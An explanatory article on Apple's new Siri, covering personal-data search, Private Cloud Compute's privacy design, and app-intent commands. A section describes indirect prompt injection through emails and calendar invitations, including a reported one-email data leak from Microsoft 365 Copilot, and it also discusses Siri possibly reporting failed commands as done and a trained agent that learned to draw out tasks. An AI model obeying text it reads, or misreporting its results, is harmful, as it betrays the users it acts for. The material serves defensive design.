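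A selection can also leave out a later message that changes the meaning of an earlier one. Some of Hayashi and Shin's invented users asked the assistant to forget a preference. On those questions, both models scored 16.7 points lower with the selected text than with the full history, because the search could return the preference without the request to forget it. Similarly, Siri could find the message in which Jamie recommends a podcast and miss the one sent a day later: "Actually, skip that, the second season is much better."

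A longer prompt is probably most useful after a search. Siri could search for Jamie's message and then give the model the whole conversation around it, including any later correction. It could also give the model more search results. In one of Hattori's tests, the top five results contained no correct passage for nine of the questions about trends and long-running activities. Extending the list to 20 results brought in a correct passage for four of those nine.

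## Keeping personal data safe while searching it

When Siri looks through messages for the podcast Jamie recommended, it handles private text that a company running the servers could read or copy. Other people wrote that text, so a stranger could also send the user an email with hidden instructions that change what Siri does. Apple can reduce the first risk with encryption and careful server design, but neither prevents the second, because Siri has to read the email to be useful.

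In February, Gurman suggested that Apple's strict stance on privacy may have slowed work on the personal-data features. He didn't mention hidden instructions, and no available source shows that they caused the February delay. Willison suggested in 2025 that security might explain the earlier delay, but called this a hunch.

### What leaves the phone

According to Apple's privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, dated 14 September 2026, software on the device identifies the data a model needs for a request. In many cases a model on the device handles the request, and no data leaves the device. For harder tasks, the device may send the request to Private Cloud Compute. The search index is on the phone, so Siri could find Jamie's messages there and send the server only the few that seem relevant. Apple doesn't list exactly what data Siri sends.

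Apple may still collect details of a request sent to a server, such as its approximate size, the features it used and how long it took. This information does not include the content of the request or the answer, and Apple does not link it to the user's account. Apple could learn from it that personal searches were taking nine seconds, but not that they were finding the wrong podcast.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) took apart the software on Apple devices for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that it chose between the device and the server in the background, without telling the user. It had no setting to keep everything on the device. On a Mac with the 2025 software, proofreading stayed on the device, but summarising an email required a server. Users can turn on a log called the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report and export a list of the requests that left their device.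 Without it, they have little way to tell which requests did.

Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* notice is dated 11 February 2026, the day of Bloomberg's report. Under this notice, Apple stored transcripts of what people said to Siri by default for up to two years, along with the type of request and whether Siri completed it. It kept the audio only if users agreed. Apple filed these records under a random identifier that changed several times an hour, rather than the user's account. A phone could also send Apple details that helped Siri understand a request, including contact names, installed apps and the podcasts a person enjoyed.

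### How Private Cloud Compute works

Encryption can protect a request on its way to a server, but the server has to decrypt it before a model can answer, and could then save a copy. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic method can by itself make a server delete data it has decrypted. Deletion depends on the server's software, so Apple designed the phone to check that software before sending anything.

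A request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The phone obtains a token, a small piece of data that shows it may use the service. Apple signs the token without seeing its contents, so it can't later connect the token to the person who received it.
2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens to use with individual requests.
3. The phone checks a server's attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, against a public log of software that Apple has approved.
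4. The phone encrypts the request and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request on without learning the phone's address.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Choosing servers at random also makes it hard for an attacker who has broken into one server to get a particular person's requests sent there.

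Apple also bars its own staff from special access to running servers. Many companies let engineers log in to inspect a faulty server, but such access could expose users' requests. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a report by the security company Sentry, explains that logs can leave an Apple server only in fields approved in advance. If a server model picks the wrong message, an engineer therefore can't read the conversation in the log and has to reproduce the fault with data that someone has agreed to share.

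### What changed on Google's servers

Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also use Nvidia chips in Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, while continuing to run its own servers. The podcast request could be one of these tasks, so some very personal requests may go to Google's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved.

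The extension is unlikely to explain the February faults, because Gurman had reported that Apple planned to run the iOS 26.4 version of Siri on its own servers.

Apple controls both the machines and the software in its own data centres, but in Google's it has to protect requests from whoever operates the machines. It does this partly with confidential computing, which *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google, 2026) describes as keeping data encrypted and isolated even while a processor works on it. The Google Cloud version uses this feature in Intel's processors and Nvidia's AI chips, and a Google security chip called Titan helps verify that each machine started correctly.

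Apple added its own protections because it did not want to rely on those features alone. It keeps a permanent record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered one. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires proof of what software is running, backed by security hardware from at least two independent companies, so a flaw in one company's chip should not be enough to fake the proof. It also keeps the encryption keys in a separate virtual machine from the software that handles incoming requests.

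Apple, not Google, decides which software can answer an Apple device. Sebastien Marineau-Mes, an executive on Apple's AI team, told reporters that Apple's devices may communicate only with software Apple has signed, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026).

Apple held the new servers to the same five requirements. The servers must keep no data after answering, enforce the rules by technical means, allow no special access while running, make it impractical to target one user, and let outsiders verify this. But Apple acknowledged in June that the Google Cloud version still lacked some protections, which Apple would add during a summer preview. It promised to publish the software for inspection, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year.

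Apple also asks permission before some features send data to Google Cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data* describes the prompt in a tool that generates shapes for documents on iOS 26, and in similar features of the Freeform drawing app on iOS 27. The article does not report such a prompt in Siri.

### What outsiders can check

Apple let auditors and selected researchers examine Private Cloud Compute within weeks of announcing it in 2024, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. It later released the Virtual Research Environment, which runs a copy of the server software in a virtual machine so researchers can watch how the software handles a request. Apple also commissioned an independent audit of the system that prepares its servers for use.

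In July 2026, Sentry reported that one of its researchers had used the research environment to find a serious flaw that could compromise the system's privacy guarantees, and that Apple had paid $150,000 for the discovery. The flaw might have lasted longer if Apple had kept its server software secret. But the case also shows that a phone can correctly verify that a server runs approved software even when that software has a security flaw.

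Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Macs and iPhones that connects to the servers. They confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but found that the servers checked tokens less strictly than Apple's documents described. A "one-time" token sometimes worked for several requests, and the servers skipped a signature check in Apple's published code. These gaps mostly affect who can use the service, and they did not let the researchers read anyone else's requests.

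The researchers also found that each one-time token comes with an extra value that can link it to the phone's longer-lived token, and so reveal which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving everything needed to make this link only to the server that processes the request. When the researchers reported their findings, Apple thanked them and clarified its documents but did not change the protocol or the checks.

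The researchers also sent thousands of test questions and found that earlier requests did not affect later answers. This fits Apple's promise not to store data but is weak evidence, because a server could keep a request for years without using it in an answer. Running the server software and looking for places where it saves data is a better test. Even then, researchers can't fully match the programs to their source code, because Apple publishes only part of the code and outsiders can't compile it to get exactly the programs that Apple runs.

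| Apple's promise | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Phones send data only to approved software | The server's proof and the public log | That the approved programs do nothing harmful in code Apple hasn't published |
| Servers delete each request | A copy of the server software in the research environment | That no undiscovered flaw lets data escape |
| Apple can't tell who sent a request | The design of the tokens and the software on the phone | That Apple and the relay company don't share internet addresses |

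The table describes the system on Apple's chips. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements in early March 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* argued in June that until Apple opened the new arrangement to the same inspection, people would largely have to take the company's word that it was secure.

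Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that consumers often lack the expertise to check Apple's claims themselves, but that the company's openness at least lets other people test them.

### Did privacy slow the work?

Gurman did not report that any engineer blamed privacy for the delay. His suggestion that privacy contributed to it is still plausible, because Apple has fewer real failures to learn from than a company that stores people's conversations.

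Suppose one personal request in 2,000 fails because a friend used a nickname for a show. If 1,000 employees each make ten such requests a day for a week, they will see the failure about 35 times. A service that keeps ten requests from each of 10 million users will have 50,000 examples of it. Thirty-five cases are enough to notice the problem, but they may not be enough to train a model to avoid it or to confirm that a fix works across many apps and ways of speaking.

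Dittmar and colleagues note that the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store chat histories and use people's input to improve their models. Apple says it does not use customers' private data or interactions to train its foundation models. It uses public, licensed, open-source and synthetic data, as well as data from dedicated studies.

Both synthetic messages and volunteers' messages have weaknesses as test data. Engineers can produce millions of synthetic conversations and know the right answer to every question about them, but invented messages may be tidier than real ones. A program asked to write "a message recommending a podcast" will probably include the word "podcast", while a real friend might send just a link and "You have to hear this". In a dedicated study, people can agree to share their real messages, but their friends wrote half of them and may not have agreed to anything.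 Academic researchers have the same difficulty, and many still test email search on the Enron messages, which are more than twenty years old.

Apple employees are the most realistic source, since they can try Siri on their own phones and show engineers what went wrong. But they may know which requests Siri handles well and phrase theirs accordingly. They are also unlikely to represent all the accents, habits and apps of Apple's customers.

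Apple's rule against training on user interactions does not cover all training. The February notice allowed the company to use stored transcripts to fine-tune, or further train, Siri and its speech recognition models. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, describes similar uses for people who opt in to sharing more. Apple may keep these users' audio, their requests and Siri's responses. Staff who grade a response may also see some context, such as the names of contacts or installed apps.

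The two statements are compatible if the models Apple fine-tunes on transcripts are separate from its foundation models, but Apple doesn't explain how it distinguishes the two. The October notice also doesn't establish what Apple now stores from Siri AI users who don't opt in.

These records should help with some of the February complaints more than others. Recordings of people who talk quickly could help engineers fix the cutting-off bug. A transcript of "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended", marked as a failure, is much less useful, because the engineer can't see Jamie's messages and so can't tell whether the search missed the right one or it never existed.

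Gurman's explanation also has a timing problem. The new Siri had not reached the public in February, so no company in Apple's position could have had logs of customers using it. A rival with looser rules could have learned from old requests and chats, but it would still have relied on staff and other testers to find faults in the new software. Privacy also does little to explain why Siri passed requests it could have handled itself to ChatGPT. When Federighi and Rockwell explained the earlier delay, they talked about architecture and quality.

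Privacy could have slowed development in other ways. Apple had to fit models onto phones or build special servers for them, and its engineers could not debug those servers as freely as ordinary ones. This probably made personal data search harder to build and improve, but no public evidence shows how much time it added, if any.

Federighi argued that the drawbacks were worth accepting because people need to trust an assistant before it can become part of their lives. He told staff that the industry usually sent a question to a server where the company could log it, see it and train on it. Gurman reported that Federighi expected the rest of the industry to adopt Apple's approach eventually. The argument is strongest for personal data search, the feature furthest behind schedule. Someone who would let a company keep a question about the weather may not want it to keep ten years of messages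 from friends, and messages that a company never stores can't be stolen from it in a later break-in.

### When a message contains instructions

None of these protections help if Siri itself misuses the data. A language model receives the user's request and the text of any messages as one stream of words. It usually treats the request as an instruction and the messages as information, but nothing in the model guarantees this, so it may follow text in an email that reads like an instruction.

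This is called "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant and only has to put text where the assistant will read it. Apple's *Secure your app*, a session at its June 2026 developer conference, calls the problem an area of active research and advises developers to work out how exposed their apps are and reduce the risk.

The session borrows Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", in which one assistant can read private data, read content from untrusted sources, and communicate with the outside world. Apple widens the third ability to any action with side effects, since deleting photos can hurt a user as much as leaking them.

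Siri AI is designed to read private data, read untrusted content and take actions. Searching the user's mail exposes it to both private data and untrusted content, because anyone who knows the user's address can send an email. App intents let it take actions. Engineers could make Siri safer by removing any one of these abilities, but it would then be unable to find Jamie's message, or unable to do anything with it.

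Apple's engineers worked through the risks with Loose Leaf, an invented social app for tea drinkers. Its assistant can plan a tea party by reading the user's calendar and friends' posts, choosing whom to invite and ordering the tea. The engineers treated the calendar as untrusted, which may surprise people who think of it as their own, because strangers can send invitations that appear in it. Then they looked at what each action could do if the model ran it at the wrong time:

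| Action | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Order tea | The user loses money |
| Post to a public feed | Private information becomes public |
| Delete a photo | The user loses it, perhaps for good |
| Set a brewing timer | Little by itself, but its label can hold text that the model reads later |

An injection can cause harm in two ways. In what Apple calls data poisoning, the assistant runs the action the user wanted but with the wrong details. For example, a user asks Siri to message Mom, and the message goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the assistant runs a different action. For example, the user asks only for a summary of an email, and the assistant opens a web page that the attacker chose.

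The distinction matters when a user checks what Siri is about to do. If Siri asks "Send this message?" when the user wanted a summary, the error is obvious. If the user did ask to send a message, the same question seems normal, and the user has to notice that the recipient is wrong. Users would therefore catch far less data poisoning if the confirmation showed only the type of action than if it showed the recipient and the full text.

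Scientific American reports that in 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that prompt injection could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used office assistant, leak private data. The attack required only a single email, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. The magazine also reported that, as of June 2026, no independent researchers had tested the new Siri outside Apple's demonstrations.

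Private Cloud Compute may make attacks harder to spot. An email provider that scans messages on its servers can notice when the same malicious text arrives in thousands of inboxes. Apple designed its AI servers so that it can't see what people send them, which probably means it can't look for this kind of repetition. It has to stop the attack on each device, or before the model runs an action.

### Apple's defences

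Apple's session covers four main defences. Two change what the model reads, and the other two restrict what it can do. The engineers said they had used some of them in designing Siri AI, but they did not say exactly which.

**Removing sensitive data.** Software can replace details such as account numbers with a placeholder before the text reaches the model, so the model can't leak them. This works well when the task doesn't need those details, as when an assistant looks at past tea orders to see which teas someone likes. It helps less with personal search, where the sensitive detail is often the answer. For example, if software removes the confirmation number from a hotel email, Siri can't tell the user what it is.

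Developers can label untrusted text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Apple calls this spotlighting. The labels add almost no overhead and leave the text intact, but they can't force the model to treat it differently. An attacker may find wording that leads the model to ignore the labels, so Apple recommends spotlighting only as an extra layer of protection.

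When the model chooses an action in an app, Apple's system estimates the risk before running it. If the risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and the action doesn't run if the user declines. The estimate depends partly on the app schema, the standard description of what an action does. The schema for deleting photos, for example, labels the action as destructive, and a developer who uses that schema gets the label automatically. The estimate also depends on the current situation, such as whether the request involves content from outside.

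A user who says "Set a timer for four minutes" shouldn't have to confirm it. But if the model sets a timer after reading a stranger's post, the label might contain the stranger's words, and a later request could bring those words back into a prompt. Apple's system can set the first timer without asking and ask the user to confirm the second. Apple has not published the rules it uses to decide.

People can use Siri from the lock screen, so a thief could ask it to read out messages. Apple sets a minimum rule for each schema on when the phone must be unlocked. Developers can make the rule stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the app won't build with Apple's tools. The rule mainly protects against someone who has the phone in hand, and it doesn't protect against a malicious email that Siri reads after the owner has unlocked the phone.

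According to Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, the system triggers confirmations and unlock requests automatically, and developers can also set them for particular situations. Apps that run their own assistant on Apple's models have to handle more of these checks themselves. Apple gives them a checkpoint that always runs after the model chooses a tool and before the tool runs. In the tea app, the developer's code requires the user to confirm every order at that point.

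None of the four defences fully covers harm caused by the answer itself. If hidden text leads Siri to give the wrong time for Mom's flight, the user could miss the flight even though Siri hasn't run a risky action that would need confirming.

### Why Apple starts with fixed checks

Apple tells developers to start with deterministic defences, which are fixed rules that ordinary code applies the same way every time, because people can audit them and work out what they guarantee. For example, a developer can confirm from the code that no tea order goes through without approval, but nobody can determine how a language model will treat the next email by reading its billions of parameters.

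Attackers can also keep trying. If a model with marked text ignores hidden instructions 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A rule that blocks deletion on a locked phone works as well on the hundredth attempt as on the first, because it doesn't depend on how the message is worded.

Fixed checks can still fail when they depend on a person. Suppose one action in 10,000 results from an attack. If Siri asks the user to confirm every action, 9,999 of every 10,000 questions will be needless, and the user will probably stop reading them. If Siri asks only about the riskiest 5%, and the attack is among them, the user answers 500 questions per attack, 499 of them about actions the user wanted. It therefore makes sense to base confirmations on risk, but not to rely on them alone.

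Apple gave no figures in the session for how many attacks its defences stop or how many ordinary tasks they interrupt. A test has to measure both, because an assistant that refused every action would be safe from action poisoning but useless. Engineers could run the same set of harmless requests with the defences on and off. If Siri completed 80 of 100 tasks without them and 74 with them, engineers would weigh the six lost tasks against the number of attacks blocked. They should also time the requests, because every confirmation adds a wait.

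The inconvenience would depend heavily on where people use Siri. Someone holding an unlocked phone can approve a message with a tap. A driver whose locked phone is in a bag might ask for the podcast Jamie recommended. If the rules require an unlocked phone before Siri can search messages, Siri will refuse, even if it would have found the right podcast. A tester could easily record that refusal as another request Siri failed to process, although the software worked as designed.

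## Carrying out voice commands inside apps

In February, Gurman said that the most advanced app commands, such as finding, editing and sending a photo in one request, were running late. He had used almost the same example in August 2025, in a passage quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Testing Revamped Siri With Apps Like Uber and YouTube* (2025). He wrote then that Siri could operate apps "like you would", including commenting on an Instagram post and adding an item to a shopping cart.

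App intents let Siri operate an app without having to read the screen and tap buttons as a person would. The app provides a list of actions, and Siri triggers one of them. This makes each action quicker and more predictable, but Siri can do only what developers have put on the list.

### From the developer's code to a sent message

Apple demonstrates the process with UnicornChat, a fictional messaging app. The developer describes the app's content, such as contacts and messages, then writes an action that sends a message. The action lists the details needed, which in the code reproduced by WWDC Notes include the text, the destination, a subject and any attachments.

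An app schema gives an action a standard meaning. Without it, one app might call the action "send" and another "post", and Siri would have to recognize that they do the same thing. A developer who adopts Apple's sendMessage schema agrees to accept message details in the format Siri uses. In a Q&A session at its June conference, Apple (2026) said that it supplies sample phrases for each schema and trains the model on them, so developers don't have to.

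Apple's example request is "Send a message to Glow in UnicornChat, saying 'What movies do you recommend?'" Siri handles it roughly like this:

1. The model picks the sendMessage action.
2. Siri matches "Glow" to a contact and fills in the text. If a required detail is missing, it asks the user.
3. If the action is risky, Siri asks the user to confirm it.
4. The app's own code sends the message, without opening the app on the screen.
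5. The app returns the sent message to Siri as a structured item, and Siri tells the user what happened.

The developer can still get the second step wrong by mishandling a detail the user never mentioned. Apple gives the example of a calendar event that repeats every week. If the user says "Move this to 10 in the evening", Siri leaves the repeat setting out of the request. If the user says "Do not repeat this event", Siri sends an instruction to clear it. An app that treats both cases as an empty value could move the event and also cancel every later one. Apple's system marks the two cases differently, but the developer has to check the mark.

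Apple also checks that apps offer complete sets of actions. According to Apple's *Messages*, an app that supports any of five messaging actions must support all five: drafting, sending, editing, unsending and marking as read. If one is missing, Apple's programming tool, Xcode, will not build the app.

Apple described all this for iOS 27. Schemas existed in an earlier form by 2024, so the February test versions may have used a similar system, but Apple has not said so.

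### Finding, editing and sending a photo

If a user says, "Find the photo of Mom at the beach, give it the dramatic filter and send it to Jamie," Siri must carry out at least three actions, and each after the first depends on the previous one's result.

| Step | What it passes on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the photo | The photo's identifier | Siri picks the wrong beach photo |
| Apply the filter | The edited photo | The app doesn't offer the edit, or only opens its editor |
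| Send it to Jamie | The sent message | Siri picks the wrong Jamie or attaches the unedited photo |
| Report back | A reply to the user | Siri says it sent the photo when it didn't |

Siri may choose the wrong photo. The library may hold forty photos of Mom at the beach, several taken a second apart, and matching the user's words to one of them is the same kind of problem as finding Jamie's podcast message. The filter and the message then both use the chosen photo's identifier, so neither step produces an error if the photo is wrong.

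Apple's *Photos* lists the photo actions that Siri recognises, including cropping, straightening, rotating, applying a filter, removing clutter and changing the exposure or warmth. The list has no action for writing on a photo or blurring one person's face. If a user asks Siri to blur a face, it should say it can't, but a language model may choose the closest available action, such as the depth effect, and blur the background instead.

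The editAsset action has a misleading name. It matches the phrase "Edit this photo", but it only opens the photo for editing. If the model chose it for the request about Mom's photo, the app would run the action successfully and leave the photo unchanged. Requests that don't give an exact amount can also cause problems. Apple's sample phrase for warmth is "Apply a warmth value of negative fifty", but most people would say "a bit warmer", and the model then has to choose the number.

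The edit can be lost before the photo reaches Jamie. Some apps save an edit over the original photo, while others create a copy with a new identifier. If the app makes a copy and Siri keeps using the identifier from the search, Jamie gets the unedited photo. The photo also has to move from one app to another, and in sample code from Apple, a photo app does this by exporting it as an ordinary image file. The developer decides what goes into that file and could export the original by mistake.

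Some developers could not get Siri to pass an image from one app to another. In the forum thread *Receiving an on‑screen image from another app via App Intents / Siri*, the developer of a photo editor wanted people to be able to say "filter this image in MyApp" while viewing a picture in Photos. In one attempt, Siri identified the requested filter but never passed the image to the app. In another, it only launched the app. A second developer could not get this to work with images in Safari, Files or Photos, and succeeded only with images already in the developer's own app.

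This conflicts with what Apple's engineers said in June, when they described exporting a photo from a message and importing it into any photo app that adopts the right schemas. The engineers may have been describing a design that the beta had not yet implemented, or the developers may have missed a step. The thread ends shortly before the public release without an answer from Apple. As a workaround, one participant suggested taking a screenshot, copying it and running the edit on the copy.

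Siri could report a failed command as a success. An app can write its own reply for Siri or, as Apple explains, return an empty result and let Siri compose one. An empty result means only that the app's code finished without reporting an error. If the phone has no signal, a messaging app might queue a photo and return an empty result, and Siri could then tell the user it had sent the photo. A developer can prevent this by having the app wait until the message has left the phone before returning a result, or by returning a reply that says the message is still waiting to be sent.

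Apple lets apps distinguish between an action that the user cancels and one that times out. A message that times out may already have been sent. If Siri simply tries again, Jamie could get the photo twice, so the app should first check whether the photo is already in the conversation.

Apple has not publicly explained how Siri AI plans a chain like this one. Its sessions mostly cover single actions and the transfer of content between apps, and a developer asked Apple about this in the forum thread *App Intents*. Apple was apparently still working on such chains after February. *Apple Prepares Siri for Multi-Step AI Requests in iOS 27* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from around the start of April that Apple was testing a way to put several requests into one command.

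Engineers can find the faulty part of a chain by testing it in layers. Apple recommends that developers first run an action on its own, without Siri, then try it in the Shortcuts app, then check in Spotlight that the phone can find the app's content, and finally speak to Siri. If the dramatic filter works in Shortcuts but fails by voice, the app's code is probably fine and the model chose the wrong action or filled in its values incorrectly. For apps that use Apple's models directly, Apple also offers a tool that checks whether the model called the right actions, in the right order and with the right values.

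### How errors build up

If finding, editing and sending each work 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole command succeeds 86% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

If each action works 90% of the time, a command that combines three of them succeeds about 73% of the time. A tester could therefore find each action fairly dependable and still report, as Apple's employees did, that commands combining them "don't function reliably in all cases".

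Checks between steps help a lot. If each of three steps works 95% of the time and the checks repair half of the errors, the command succeeds 93% of the time (0.975³) instead of 86%. If each step works 90% of the time, the same checks raise the command's success rate from 73% to 86%. But for the command to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.7% of the time, or fail only once in 300 attempts.

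Errors in different steps are often not independent, meaning that an error in one step changes the chance of an error in another. A mumbled request, for example, might lead Siri to pick both the wrong photo and the wrong contact. When errors fall on the same requests, fewer requests fail overall. If every error fell on the same 5% of requests, the command would succeed 95% of the time. If no request had more than one error, the failures would add up to 15%, and the command would succeed 85% of the time. The 86% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the lowest possible success rate for three steps that each succeed 95% of the time.

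Real commands can still fail more often, because a step may be less reliable in a chain than in its own test. Engineers might test the filter on photos already open in the editing app, where it works 95% of the time. If it works only 85% of the time on photos from another app, the full command succeeds 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95). Multiplying the results of separate tests would overestimate the success rate, so engineers also have to test the whole chain.

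If the model that chose the wrong photo also checks that choice, it may make the same mistake again. Ordinary code can't tell which beach photo the user had in mind, but it can catch some other errors more dependably. In Apple's sample app, the description of a photo includes its current filter, so software could confirm that the dramatic filter was on before sending anything. It could also compare the recipient of the returned message with the contact Siri had chosen.

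### Actions that apps don't offer

Checks can't help if the app has no action for Siri to run. Apple's *App schema domains* lists 13 groups of schemas that work with Siri. They cover audio, calendars, the camera, clocks, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone calls, photos, reminders, and searching or opening content in apps. Eight other groups, including books, web browsing, spreadsheets and word processing, work with the Shortcuts app but not with Siri.

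Developers complained about this soon after the June announcement. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah described an app that can create tags and attach them to contacts. Neither action matches a schema. Another participant pointed to a hiking app, one of Apple's samples. Trails don't fit any of the groups, so the developer has no supported way to let users ask Siri to compare two routes. In *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a developer asked how to support the command "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4".

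Apple's engineers suggested some partial solutions. A shopping app can let Siri open its search page with the results for "bicycle", and the user finishes the order by hand. A developer can also register a fixed phrase for an important action, though Siri is then less flexible about wording. A participant in zulfishah's thread proposed a more elaborate, untested workaround. The app would contain its own AI assistant, and Siri would send it requests through the messaging schema. This might give Siri access to almost any action, but a second model would have to interpret every request, and Siri's safety checks might treat the request as an ordinary message.

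A developer asked the engineers why Apple uses fixed schemas when ChatGPT and Claude can work from instructions written in plain language. They answered that schemas let people use the same phrases in every app, let Apple add languages without work from each developer, and identify actions that need care, such as sending money. The last reason is the strongest, because if developers could describe actions in any words, Siri would have to infer from the description whether "settle up with Jamie" shows a balance or makes a payment.

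But Siri depends on thousands of companies to write the code and keep it working, and some may see little benefit. In *The Intelligent OS*, McCullough (2026) tells Android developers that success increasingly means completing people's tasks rather than getting them to open an app. A taxi company, which gets paid for the ride, can accept that more easily than a company that earns money from ads in its app.

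### Operating the screen like a person

An assistant can avoid this dependence by using apps the way people do. Software takes a screenshot, a model decides what to tap or type, and the process repeats until the task is done. No developer has to declare anything, so in principle the assistant can use any app that a person can.

The photo request might take 12 taps and swipes this way, compared with three declared actions. If each step works 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the 12 taps and swipes all succeed 89% of the time, and the three declared actions 97%. An assistant that operates the screen can make up some of the difference because it can check the result of every tap. If it opens the wrong photo, it may detect the mistake and go back.

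| | Declared actions | Operating the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Apps covered | Those with the right schemas | In principle, any app |
| Work for app developers | Code for each action | None |
| Steps in the photo example | About 3 | About 12 |
| Common failures | Missing actions, lost results | Misread screens, wrong taps, getting stuck |

Google is using both methods on Android. According to Android Developers, apps can declare actions through a system called AppFunctions, which already works for calendars, notes and tasks, and screen automation can handle apps that don't support it. InfoQ (2026) notes that after Google's assistant, Gemini, finds images through AppFunctions, they can stay available for later requests to edit or share them. The photo request needs this kind of handover.

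Screen automation currently covers much less than it could in principle. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes it as a beta feature that handles tasks such as booking rides and ordering food on a few Pixel and Galaxy phones in the United States and Korea. It supported six apps when 9to5Google tried it. In one test, the tester had to restart the phone to exit a full-screen preview.

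Apple is researching the method too. In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real apps, using up to 512 virtual iPhones at once. One part of the system plans the next step in words, and another finds the right place on the screen. A separate model compared the screen before and after each step and rewarded progress, unless it was accidental. It also penalised carrying on after the task was complete.

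Rewarding every step encouraged the model to draw tasks out, so the researchers reduced the value of later step rewards but kept the full reward for finishing the task. On Android, where it had not practised in this way, the model succeeded nearly seven times as often as a version trained only on recorded examples. On real iPhone apps, it matched Gemini 3.1 Pro despite having only 8 billion parameters. Its small size matters because the strongest models often cost several dollars per task, according to Duan and colleagues.

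### What phone tests have found

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the new Siri's job. It uses 26 iPhone apps, built for the test and filled with the data of an invented user, Jordan Avery. When Jordan orders from a restaurant in one app, the charge appears in the banking app and a receipt arrives by email. The models had up to 50 steps to complete each of 133 tasks. One task was to find a recent food order, the matching bank charge and the emailed receipt, and write down any differences in price.

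Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result when it received a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen as well as a picture:

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Picture only | Picture and description |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in one app | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| Tasks in several apps | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Tasks about the user's habits | 8.7% | 54.3% |
| All tasks | 26.3% | 51.9% |

With the description, the model could also open apps directly and select buttons by name. In one task, which involved ordering food and then messaging colleagues, the version with only pictures got stuck on a small payment control and never reached the messaging app. The version with the description finished in 22 steps. Other companies can get this description only through Apple's developer tools on a Mac, but Apple controls the operating system and could supply it to Siri.

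The results for tasks that span several apps are lower than a simple calculation suggests. An assistant that succeeds in one app 81.5% of the time would complete three such tasks in a row 54% of the time if the errors were independent. Jang and colleagues' tasks involved two to eight apps, and the model also had to carry information from one app to the next. The 50-step limit may have ended some attempts early.

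An assistant can lose track of such information even when every tap is correct. *A Task-State Representation for Long-Horizon Mobile GUI Agents* (2026) gave models a structured record of a task's progress. On *MobileWorld*, a test with long tasks across several Android apps, this raised one model's success rate by 12 percentage points and another's by 9. For the photo request, such a record could show that the filter had created a new copy and that Siri still had to send it.

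Results vary widely between tests:

- *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a success rate of 82.1% for its 27-billion-parameter model on the *MobileWorld* tasks that use only the screen.
- In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.27% of tasks. Leading models reached 59–60% in Chinese apps but only about 39–41% in English ones.

So no single success rate applies to Siri. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) tests one reason the rates vary, which is that an assistant may complete a task in a familiar app but fail at the same task in a similar one. Newer models have come out since most of these tests, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do now.

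Declared actions help only if the model uses them. ToolSandbox, an early test of tool use that Apple published in 2024, included tasks where one action depended on another, such as turning on a phone's mobile connection before sending a message. Its scores are too old to be a guide to Siri AI. A later test on desktop computers offered 158 tools in seven applications. According to *MobileWorld* (2025), the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%. But *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that even strong models in that test used the tools on only 36.3% of tasks, and that adding tools without suitable training can make a screen-operating assistant worse.

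Jang and colleagues saw a similar effect with smaller models. GPT-5.4 Mini completed 26.3% of their tasks with pictures alone and 15.8% with the extra description and actions. A long list of actions could therefore cause mistakes if Siri uses a small model on the phone.

These researchers also had to judge whether a task had succeeded, which is difficult for an assistant too. Jang and colleagues had a model review the screenshots, actions and final answer from each attempt. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on 89% of the 128 attempts the graders checked. If Siri used a similar review to decide whether to say "Done", it would sometimes report a failure as a success.

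### Undo and the cost of a mistake

How reliable Siri has to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose adding a filter takes 30 seconds by hand and 5 seconds by voice. When Siri gets it wrong, the user spends another 10 seconds noticing and undoing the mistake, then 30 seconds adding the filter by hand. At 86% reliability, the average is 10.6 seconds (5 + 0.14 × 40), so Siri still saves a lot of time. It would break even at 37.5% reliability, although few people would put up with so many mistakes.

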